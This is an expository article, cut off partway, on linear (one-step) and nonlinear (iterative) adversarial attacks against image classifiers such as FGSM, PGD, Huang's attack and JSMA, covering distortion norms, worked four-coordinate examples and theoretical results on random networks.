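# Linear and Nonlinear Adversarial Attacks: Cost, Distortion Norms and Crafting in Bulk

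## What linear and nonlinear attacks are

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The attacker starts with a picture that a neural network labels correctly and changes its pixel values, by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network returns a different label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) did this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by changing each pixel value by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

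A linear attack calculates once how the network's output responds to small changes in the input, then alters the input in a single step. A nonlinear attack takes many smaller steps, repeating the calculation at each one. "Linear" describes the approximation the attack relies on; the network itself is usually nonlinear in both cases.

### Classifiers, gradients and access

A classifier is a function f that assigns an input x to one of K classes. Here x is a vector of numbers, such as pixel intensities. A neural network computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class i and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\sigma_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. A loss function $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits a label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log \sigma_y$, which is near zero when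 the probability of y is near 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input, and can use the input gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$ to do so, which is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. The Jacobian contains the derivative of every class output with respect to every input coordinate, with one row per class. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, the input gradient has 784 entries and the Jacobian has 7,840. To get a gradient, the attacker evaluates the network once (a forward pass) and then propagates derivatives back from the output to the input (a backward pass). Researchers measure an attack's computation by counting these passes.

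The perturbation is the vector r that the attacker adds to a genuine input x, and x + r is the adversarial input. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and needs f(x + r) = t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that a targeted attack can be turned into an untargeted one by running it against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, sometimes call the output a "candidate" adversarial image because the network may not misclassify it.

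Computing a gradient through a network requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) rank attackers by what they know and place their own attack one level below the top, because it needs the trained network but not the training data. An attacker without white-box access can train a substitute network on the target's outputs and attack the substitute. The resulting inputs often fool the target too, so the white-box requirement is less restrictive than it sounds.

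### Four measures of distortion

There are four common ways to measure how slightly an input has been changed. For an input with four coordinates, one possible perturbation is r = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. Its ℓ0 value is the number of coordinates changed, 2. The ℓ0 value is not strictly a norm, because doubling r doubles the other three values but leaves ℓ0 unchanged.

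The choice matters because the measures disagree about which of two perturbations is smaller. Compare r with an even spread of small changes, s = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2):

| Measure | What it records | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ℓ0 | coordinates changed | 2 | 4 |

The spread-out perturbation is the smaller of the two under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but the larger under ℓ1 and ℓ0. An attacker who keeps ℓ0 small changes a few pixels, perhaps drastically, whereas one who keeps ℓ∞ small may change every pixel slightly. These measurements don't establish which change a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best because no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

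Distortion values also depend on how the experimenter scales the pixels. Carlini and Wagner report distortions on a scale from 0 to 1, and Kurakin and colleagues on one from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range for pixels between 0 and 1, but an eighth for pixels between −1 and 1. On any scale, x + r must stay within the pixel range to be a valid image.

### The distinction drawn in 2018

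The terms "linear attack" and "nonlinear attack" come from *EagleEye* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2018), a technical report mainly about a detector for adversarial inputs. In every attack it surveys, the attacker first estimates how much each input coordinate affects the output (saliency estimation) and then uses the estimates to choose which coordinates to change (perturbation selection). In a linear attack, the attacker does both steps once, using a linear approximation of the network around x. In a nonlinear attack, the attacker changes several coordinates after each estimate, checks whether the network now gives the target class, and if not, repeats both steps from the altered input.

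Ji and colleagues give two examples each of linear and nonlinear attacks. Their linear examples are Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every coordinate by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of the input gradient, and Huang's attack, which takes a similar step from the Jacobian. Their nonlinear examples are Papernot's attack, usually known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a couple of pixels per round, and Carlini's modification of it.

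That last name can mislead, because researchers nearly always use "the Carlini and Wagner attack" to mean one of the optimisation methods in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The attack in the 2018 survey comes from a much shorter paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), in which Carlini and Wagner adapted Papernot's attack to get past defensive distillation.

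On the strength of this division, Ji and colleagues make three claims:

1. Linear attacks are cheaper, because they need the gradient or Jacobian only once, while nonlinear attacks often need many rounds of it.
2. Because linear attacks are efficient, an attacker can use them to craft adversarial inputs in large numbers.
3. Existing linear attacks often measure distortion by the ℓ∞ norm, while existing nonlinear attacks try to minimise the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm.

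The claim about computation is more certain than the claim about bulk production, because it is close to true by definition. The open questions are how much computation is saved and whether there is still a saving after counting failed attempts. The claim about bulk production rests on the further inference that an attacker who wants many adversarial inputs needs each attempt to take little computation. Whether that is right depends on how many of these attempts work.

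The claim about norms is an observation about a handful of published attacks, and it looks shaky even on the survey's own evidence. According to a footnote, Huang's attack also comes in ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions. Neither of the two nonlinear examples minimises ℓ2. The survey also gives an ℓ1 norm for Papernot's attack but defines it as the number of distorted components, which is ℓ0. The slip is understandable, because Ji and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1 and the attack pushes each chosen pixel all the way to one end. A pixel that flips from black to white changes by 2, so for a purely black and white image the ℓ1 norm is twice the number of changed pixels. With grey pixels, the ratio varies.

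### Two questions inside one split

A deeper problem with the 2018 division is that it conflates how many times to compute the gradient with what to optimise, though an attacker decides these separately.

Kurakin and colleagues had already drawn a clearer distinction in 2016, based on the number of gradients. A one-step method computes only one gradient to produce its candidate, while an iterative method applies many gradient updates. They add that one-step methods are "often" the exact solution to a linear approximation of the loss or the model, so Ji and colleagues' word "linear" fits these methods. "Nonlinear" fits iterative methods less well, because many of them also use a linear approximation at every step and differ from a one-step attack only in recomputing it each time.

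On what to optimise, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, sort attacks into two families. In a fixed-budget attack the attacker sets a limit ε on the distortion and looks for the worst error within it:

$$\max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(x + r, y)$$

In a minimum-norm attack the attacker insists on an error and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces one:

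$$\min_r \; \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) \neq y$$

Researchers score fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks differently. For a fixed-budget attack, they report the success rate, which is the share of inputs that the attack turns into errors at a given ε. For a minimum-norm attack, they report the mean or median size of the perturbations, where the median is the budget at which half the attempts succeed. A success rate at one budget and a median perturbation size are not directly comparable, as Cinà and colleagues complain, and many claims that one attack beats another rest on setups that differ in this or some other way.

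Neither answer forces the other, and all four combinations exist:

| | Fixed-budget | Minimum-norm |
|---|---|---|
| One-step (linear) | FGSM | Huang's attack |
| Iterative (nonlinear) | projected gradient descent (PGD) | JSMA |

FGSM belongs at the top left because Goodfellow and colleagues derived it as the best perturbation, under a linear approximation of the loss, within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. The top right is the cell one might expect to be empty, since looking for the smallest perturbation sounds like a job for repeated search. But Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, compute the Jacobian once, use it to estimate the smallest perturbation that would reach each wrong class, and return the smallest of those. The answer is only as good as the linear approximation, so it may fall short of causing an error at all. (Ji and colleagues present the same attack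 in a fixed-budget form, as a sign step of chosen size.)

PGD, at the bottom left, is an iterated gradient attack that brings the perturbation back within the distortion limit whenever a step takes it outside. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes PGD as a direct approach to the fixed-budget problem, and FGSM as a quick one that explores too little of the space within the budget. JSMA, at the bottom right, starts from the minimum-norm problem, which Papernot and colleagues state explicitly. It approaches this problem greedily and stops as soon as the network predicts the target class.

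None of the four attacks in the 2018 survey is an iterative fixed-budget attack, although Kurakin and colleagues had described one, the basic iterative method, in 2016. The omission matters for the claim about norms because both of the survey's nonlinear attacks are minimum-norm attacks that measure distortion by counting changed pixels. Nobody could tell from them whether the choice of norm goes with working in rounds or with minimising. PGD separates the two because it works in rounds without minimising a norm, and it most often uses ℓ∞.

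The two objectives are not entirely distinct. Ji and colleagues treat all four of their attacks as minimum-distortion attacks and build their detector on that premise. For FGSM, they assume an attacker who tries different step sizes and keeps the smallest one that works. Carlini and Wagner instead describe FGSM as "designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal", and not meant to find minimal perturbations. Both readings are fair. Trying several step sizes requires extra forward passes but no extra gradient, so the attack remains linear. It finds the shortest successful step in the one direction it computed, but a shorter perturbation may well exist in another direction.

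Attacks that aim for a small perturbation also differ in how thoroughly they minimise it. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides attacks into three groups: those with a set distortion; those that always cause an error, though the distortion may be large, such as DeepFool; and those that seek the smallest distortion, such as Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method. Attacks in the third group typically need more computation than those in the second.

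Recent papers mostly use Kurakin and colleagues' terms or similar ones. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) calls FGSM a "one-step attack" and PGD iterative, and runs PGD for ten steps in its main experiments. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) contrasts FGSM's "single step" with its "iterative variants". *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes a T-step attack, which passes through the model T times. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) divides attacks into one-step, iterative and optimisation-based, but notes that its main example of an optimisation-based method is also iterative, so the classes overlap. For most purposes, a reader can take "linear" to mean "one-step" and "nonlinear" to mean "iterative", provided they infer nothing about the objective or the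 norm from either word.

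## How a linear attack finds a perturbation from one gradient

An attacker who computes only one gradient has to get the whole perturbation out of it. Suppose the attacker wants to raise some score F. It could be the loss, or it could be the lead of a target class, meaning the target's score minus the score of the class the network currently predicts. (The lead is negative until the attack succeeds.) Close to x, the score is approximately a linear function of the perturbation:

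$$F(x + r) \approx F(x) + g \cdot r, \qquad g = \nabla_x F(x)$$

Here g · r is the sum of the products $g_i r_i$. The attacker can't change F(x), so they try to make g · r as large as possible while keeping the size of r within a limit δ. Each of the usual norms has a formula for the best r, so the attacker doesn't need to search for it.

### The best step under each norm

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate may move by up to δ whatever the others do. The best choice is to move every coordinate the full distance in whichever direction raises the score:

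$$r = \delta \cdot \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \delta \sum_i |g_i| = \delta \|g\|_1$$

Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker chooses among vectors of length δ. The product g · r is largest when r points the same way as g, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$r = \delta \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \delta \|g\|_2$$

Under an ℓ1 limit, the coordinates share one budget, and each unit spent on coordinate i gains $|g_i|$. The attacker does best by spending everything on the coordinate k with the largest $|g_k|$. Writing $e_k$ for the vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere:

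$$r = \delta \cdot \text{sign}(g_k)\, e_k, \qquad \text{gain} = \delta \max_i |g_i| = \delta \|g\|_\infty$$

In each case the gain is δ times the dual norm of the gradient g. Huang and colleagues define the dual norm as the largest value of g · v over all v of size at most 1, with size measured in the norm that limits the step. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The smallest step that achieves a gain of c has size c divided by the dual norm of g. The same calculation therefore solves both the fixed-budget and the minimum-norm problems, as far as the linear approximation holds. The ℓ0 count has no such formula, because an attacker limited to one coordinate can still change it by any amount.

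Take an input with four coordinates, and let g = (4, −2, 2, −1) be the gradient of the target class's lead. The target trails by 0.9, so the attacker needs a gain of 0.9. The dual norms are

$$\|g\|_1 = 9, \qquad \|g\|_2 = \sqrt{16 + 4 + 4 + 1} = 5, \qquad \|g\|_\infty = 4$$

and dividing 0.9 by each gives smallest steps of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.18 in ℓ2 and 0.225 in ℓ1.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | Its ℓ∞ | Its ℓ2 | Its ℓ1 |
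|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | (0.144, −0.072, 0.072, −0.036) | 0.144 | 0.18 | 0.324 |
| ℓ1 | (0.225, 0, 0, 0) | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

All three perturbations gain 0.9 (the first gains 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1), and each is the smallest of the three in its own norm. They come from the same gradient and need the same computation, so the linear method gives ℓ∞ no advantage over the other norms.

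The formulas ignore the pixel range, which matters most for ℓ1. If the first pixel is already at 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, it can rise by only 0.1, for a gain of 0.4. The attacker has to get the remaining 0.5 by changing the coordinates with gradient ±2 by a total of 0.25, so the ℓ1 size grows from 0.225 to 0.35. An ℓ∞ attacker can clip each coordinate at the end of the range. The clipped step is still the best one within the limit, though its gain is smaller.

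### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM is the ℓ∞ solution applied to the loss the network was trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the untargeted version as

$$r = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

where y is the true label, so the step raises the loss on the right answer. In the targeted version, as Ji and colleagues give it, the attacker uses the target label t and reverses the sign, because the aim is now to lower a loss:

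$$r = -\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, t)\right)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the ℓ∞ limit by arguing that a classifier has no good reason to respond when every pixel changes by less than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

FGSM involves no approximation for logistic regression, which separates two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, with a single weight vector w. The loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$, is nonlinear, but it depends on x only through w · x + b and always rises as y(w · x + b) falls. The step −εy · sign(w) lowers y(w · x + b) by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the most that any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit can. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unmodified images and 99% of images perturbed with FGSM at ε = 0.25.

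With more than two classes, the loss gradient is a compromise. Differentiating the cross-entropy gives

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_{j \neq y} \sigma_j \left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

which is the sum of the gradients of every wrong class's lead (measured in logits), each weighted by the probability that the network gives that class. If one wrong class is much more probable than the rest, untargeted FGSM is nearly a targeted attack on it. If two wrong classes are equally probable and the gradients of their leads point in opposite directions, they cancel, and the attacker may learn little from the loss gradient even though either class is within reach.

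### Huang's attack

Huang and colleagues avoid the compromise by treating each wrong class separately. They linearise the softmax probabilities, with $H_j$ as class j's row of the Jacobian. For class j to catch up with the true class y, the approximation requires

$$(H_j - H_y) \cdot r \ge \sigma_y - \sigma_j$$

This is the four-coordinate problem again, with the difference of two Jacobian rows as g and the gap in probability as the gain needed. With $D = H_j - H_y$, the smallest steps are

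$$r_{\ell_\infty} = \frac{\sigma_y - \sigma_j}{\|D\|_1}\,\text{sign}(D), \qquad r_{\ell_2} = \frac{\sigma_y - \sigma_j}{\|D\|_2^2}\, D, \qquad r_{\ell_1} = \frac{\sigma_y - \sigma_j}{\|D\|_\infty}\,\text{sign}(D_k)\, e_k$$

where k is again the position of the largest entry. (The paper prints the ℓ1 formula without the sign, and a reader who copies it will step the wrong way whenever that entry is negative.) A step aimed at class j may not end in class j, because a third class can overtake both on the way, but an untargeted attacker doesn't mind. Huang and colleagues prove that the smallest of these steps, which is the one the attacker keeps, is also the smallest perturbation that brings the linearised network to an error.

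They also give a fixed-budget version that lowers the probability of the true class. The printed solutions are missing a minus sign, and with it restored, the ℓ∞ form is FGSM.

To compare the directions, Huang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to 99.1% validation accuracy and attacked it with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 4.0. The step from the Jacobian rows reduced accuracy slightly more than an ℓ2 step from the loss gradient, and both reduced it much more than the sign step. The comparison is a little unfair to the sign step, which is optimal for ℓ∞, because they measured every perturbation in ℓ2. In the four-coordinate example, a sign step with an ℓ2 length of 0.18 moves each coordinate by 0.09 and gains 0.81, while an ℓ2 step of the same length gains 0.9. The small difference between the Jacobian and loss steps is more informative, because the Jacobian requires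 a gradient for every class. Huang and colleagues used the loss when they needed adversarial inputs for training.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, a 2024 conference paper by Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, also uses the ratio of gap to gradient, but to choose which wrong classes an iterative attack should target. It describes the gap as the distance an attacker has to cover and the size of the gradient difference as the speed. The ratio is computed once, at the original image. The method was tested on Swin-L, a classifier for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) trained to resist attacks. Attacking the nine classes with the smallest ratios left Swin-L 59.84% accurate, compared with 59.94% when the nine most probable wrong classes were attacked. The improvement was small, but on one of the additional images it fooled, the vulnerable class ranked only 52nd by the network's confidence,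 so an attack limited to the most probable classes would have missed it.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A step of 0.1 gained 0.9 in the example because four coordinates contributed, and real images have far more coordinates. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if a linear model's weight vector has n entries of average magnitude m, a sign step of size ε changes the output by εmn. The total change therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each coordinate stays the same.

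A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. With ε = 0.007, the average coordinate contributes 0.007m, and together they contribute about 1,054m. The contributions add up because the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. With random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.007m√n, or 2.7m, if the weights were all of similar size. This is why a network can withstand visible random noise but fail on a much fainter perturbation that follows the gradient.

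Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they behave too much like linear models. This became known as the linearity hypothesis. Researchers had earlier suspected that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers deliberately design networks to behave linearly. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, outputs max(0, t), which is linear on either side of zero, and this makes networks built from it easier to train. If the hypothesis is right, a perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should also cause errors in a deep network.

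They tested this on networks of the time:

| Data | Model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The softmax classifier has a single linear layer. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, a perturbation with an ε of 0.25 is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this size by arguing that an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

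These results are for undefended networks from 2014 and don't predict how well FGSM works against a current model. They are also weaker evidence for the linearity hypothesis than they look, because FGSM succeeds whenever the loss keeps rising far enough along one line, even if the loss function curves considerably.

### Proofs for random networks

Theorists have since proved a version of the hypothesis for untrained networks with random weights. The proofs start from the linear case. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any given input x, so w · x typically has a magnitude of only about $\|w\|_2\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. The step needed to change the sign of the output is this magnitude divided by the dual norm $\|w\|_2$, or about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. For d = 150,528, that is roughly a quarter of one per cent of the length of the input. A random network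 has adversarial inputs at the same distance if it is close enough to linear over that distance.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is usually enough to find an adversarial example in such networks. They extended a 2020 result by Daniely and Shacham that required many gradient steps and a hidden layer much narrower than the input. Bubeck and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer, Gaussian weights and an input of length $\sqrt{d}$. With high probability, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1, so under the linear approximation the output changes sign at a distance of order 1. The gradient hardly changes until the attacker has moved a distance comparable to $\sqrt{d}$, so the approximation holds over the much shorter distance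 the attack needs, even though the network may be very complicated at the larger scale.

Their theorem for smooth activation functions allows any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLU, the width must be between about $d \log^2 d$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. They also ran the attack on random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, and both the input dimension and the width above 50, a single step flipped the sign of the output in all 10,000 trials. Deeper networks reached the same rate at larger sizes. They add that for ReLU networks, a single direction computed from the weights alone would work for every input.

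Later papers removed some of these conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided the narrowest layer isn't too narrow compared with the widest. It also showed that if the depth grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function and so has no adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) dropped the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function in common use. It could do so because its proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, which is the direction the attacker takes.

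All of these results concern fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Image classifiers are more often convolutional, applying the same small filter at each position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial inputs, but the proof gives no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that a single gradient step works for these networks too, changing the predicted class with probability at least 0.95.

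Daniely and Mehalel show that, with high probability, there are constants a and C such that the output at x is at most a in absolute value, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. Along a straight step of that length, the slope stays at 2C/3 or more, so the output moves by at least 4a/3, which is enough to carry it past zero. Most of the proof concerns the third condition, and it uses a Fourier decomposition to bound how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input.

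Their theorem still requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too much from one to the next, and an activation function with a continuous second derivative. The last condition excludes ReLU but not smoothed versions of it, though they conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

The bigger gap is between random and trained networks. Training changes the weights so that the output responds to the data, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear afterward. Melamed and colleagues partly answer this question. They prove that a two-layer network with a suitable smooth activation function stays nearly linear after training, in directions perpendicular to the data, if the data lie in a much lower-dimensional subspace and training adjusts only the first layer. They also measured how much the gradient changes between an image and a point on the edge of a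 typical ℓ∞ budget, using one ImageNet and one CIFAR-100 classifier. It barely changed in random directions but changed more in the gradient's own direction, as small deviations accumulated. The average change was about the same for both datasets, even though ImageNet inputs have nearly 50 times as many coordinates.

Melamed and colleagues interpret this as near-linearity, but they accept that standard classifiers are "not entirely linear" at this scale, because multi-step attacks succeed more often. Both measured classifiers had been trained to resist attacks. Enforcing local linearity is one known way to make a network more robust, so ordinary networks may well be less linear than these two.

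### When one step misses

A lemma from Bubeck and colleagues says how wrong an ℓ2 step can go. If the attacker takes a step that should gain η according to the linear approximation, then

$$|\text{actual gain} - \eta| \;\le\; |\eta| \cdot \max_{v} \frac{\|\nabla F(x + v) - \nabla F(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla F(x)\|_2}$$

where v ranges over all perturbations no longer than the step. If the gradient changes by at most 10% over that region, the step delivers within 10% of what the attacker expected, and aiming slightly too far makes up the difference. If the gradient changes by as much as its own length, the lemma guarantees nothing.

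Curvature can make the planned step in the four-coordinate example fail. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 5t from an ℓ2 step of length t. If the true gain is 5t − 5t², the planned step of 0.18 gains only 0.738 instead of the required 0.9. The attacker can still succeed by increasing the step length to about 0.235 in the same direction. Now suppose the curvature is twice as large, so the true gain is 5t − 10t². The gain peaks at 0.625 when t = 0.25, so no step length in this direction is enough. A perturbation that gains 0.9 may still exist nearby in another direction, but the attacker needs a new gradient to find that direction. Networks trained on FGSM inputs can resist one-step attacks while remaining vulnerable to multi-step ones.

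One step can also miss because the gradient has almost vanished, which may be due to the softmax function. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is tiny. FGSM is mostly unaffected because it uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. It fails when the values are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, since FGSM doesn't change an input coordinate whose gradient is zero.

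A vanishing gradient affects Huang's attack earlier and in the opposite way, making the step too long because the attack divides by the size of the gradient. For example, if a two-class network has logits that are exactly linear in the input and gives the true class a probability of 95%, the step computed from the softmax probabilities is about three times as long as necessary. At 99%, it is almost eleven times as long. The attack still causes an error if the pixel range allows such a step, but the perturbation is far from minimal. For this network, computing the step from the logits gives exactly the right length.

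In other cases the gradient is zero because the network really is flat around x. Montanari and Wu give an example in which the input is small and each hidden unit outputs max(0, t − 1), where t is the value it receives. With high probability t is well below 1 for every unit, so all the units are inactive and stay inactive under a small perturbation. Neither switching to logits nor taking more gradients at nearby points will help here, because there is no adversarial input near x.

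## How a nonlinear attack searches step by step

When the gradient changes on the way to the class boundary, an attacker can stop partway and compute it again. The four-coordinate example shows what this gains. The gradient at x is still g = (4, −2, 2, −1) and the target class still trails by 0.9, but suppose the first coordinate now saturates, so that the true gain is

$$g \cdot r - 8r_1^2$$

An attacker who computes the gradient only at x misses the extra term, because its slope there is zero. Using the ℓ1 formula, they still raise the first coordinate by 0.225, which now gains 0.495 instead of 0.9. Changing only the first coordinate gains $4r_1 - 8r_1^2$, which peaks at 0.5 when $r_1 = 0.25$, so a longer step barely helps.

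An attacker who recomputes the gradient at each step sees the first coordinate's slope fall as $4 - 16r_1$. At $r_1 = 0.125$, the gain is 0.375 and the slope is 2, the same rate of gain as lowering the second coordinate. The attacker then lowers the second coordinate by 0.2625 to gain the remaining 0.525. The resulting perturbation, (0.125, −0.2625, 0, 0), gains 0.9 with an ℓ1 size of 0.3875, the smallest ℓ1 size that achieves this gain.

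Saturation affects ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks less because their steps use every coordinate. An ℓ2 step in the original direction succeeds at a length of 0.238 instead of the planned 0.18, and a sign step succeeds at 0.111 per coordinate instead of 0.1. The sign step reaches the best point within the ℓ∞ limit as long as each coordinate's slope keeps its sign everywhere within that limit, however much the slopes vary in size. Here the first coordinate's slope changes sign only at 0.25, so recomputing the slopes doesn't help an ℓ∞ attacker whose limit is below 0.25.

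Slopes in trained networks can change sign. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared the resulting perturbations with the gradient at the original image. Larger perturbations correlated less with that gradient, and some had a negative inner product with it. Under the linear approximation at x, a perturbation with a negative inner product should lower the loss. A one-step attack that uses that gradient to raise the loss could not have found such a perturbation, because the best step under each of the three norms has a positive inner product with the gradient.

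A nonlinear attack usually repeats a linear step much like those in the previous section. Nonlinear attacks differ in which step they repeat, how far each step moves the input and when they stop.

### JSMA: two pixels per round

JSMA is the published attack most similar to the coordinate-switching in the example. Papernot and colleagues motivate it with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large in a narrow band of inputs and small elsewhere, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change in the input will produce a large change in the output.

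Each round begins with the Jacobian at the current input, including all the changes made so far. For each coordinate i, the attacker computes two numbers from it:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $F_j$ is the network's output for class j, so $\alpha_i$ is the effect of raising coordinate i on the output for the target class t, and $\beta_i$ is the combined effect on the outputs for all other classes. The saliency of the coordinate is $\alpha_i|\beta_i|$ if raising it would increase the target's output and decrease the combined output of the other classes, and zero otherwise. A similar formula with the signs reversed covers coordinates that the attacker should lower.

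Few single pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues add up the values for two pixels at a time and choose the best pair. In their illustration, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1, and fails because it slightly raises the other classes' scores. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6, and fails because it slightly lowers the target's score. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which passes easily. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and larger groups would mean far more combinations.

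The attacker then changes both pixels by a fixed amount θ. In the first MNIST experiments, θ is +1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a chosen pixel goes straight to full intensity. Once a pixel reaches either end of the range, the attack no longer considers it. The attack stops when the network predicts t, when no candidate pixels remain, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds, which is set by the largest share of pixels the attacker is willing to change. If the attacker is willing to change 112 pixels, the maximum is 56 rounds at two pixels per round.

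JSMA is greedy, and with θ = 1 it can't undo a bad choice. It also recomputes the derivatives only between rounds, although a linear approximation may be inaccurate when a pixel changes by the full range. In the saturating example, raising the first coordinate by 1 would reduce the target's lead by 4 (4 − 8 = −4). On MNIST digits, which are mostly black background, large changes to a few pixels evidently work well enough.

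Descriptions of the attack differ on which outputs to differentiate. Papernot and colleagues write the attack in terms of the network's output probabilities, but Carlini and Wagner describe the original as using the logits, and call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F. The choice matters because softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so any gain for the target is an equal loss for the other classes combined, and $\beta_i = -\alpha_i$ for every pixel. The saliency is then $\alpha_i^2$, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest positive α. The search over pairs therefore matters only for logits, and the two compensating pixels in the illustration could not occur with probabilities.

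### The variant in the 2018 survey

Ji and colleagues use the name "Carlini's attack" for a version of JSMA modified to work on networks trained with defensive distillation. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, during training and removes the division afterward. The network compensates by learning much larger logits. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average ℓ1 norm of 482 for the logits, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

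Large logits make an existing flaw in JSMA-Z much worse. The attack weights all logit changes equally, regardless of their effect on the prediction. A wrong class whose logit rises from −100 to −90 still has a probability of practically zero, while a leading class whose logit falls from 10 to 0 may no longer be the predicted class. JSMA-Z therefore rejects useful pixels because of their effect on classes that have no chance of being predicted.

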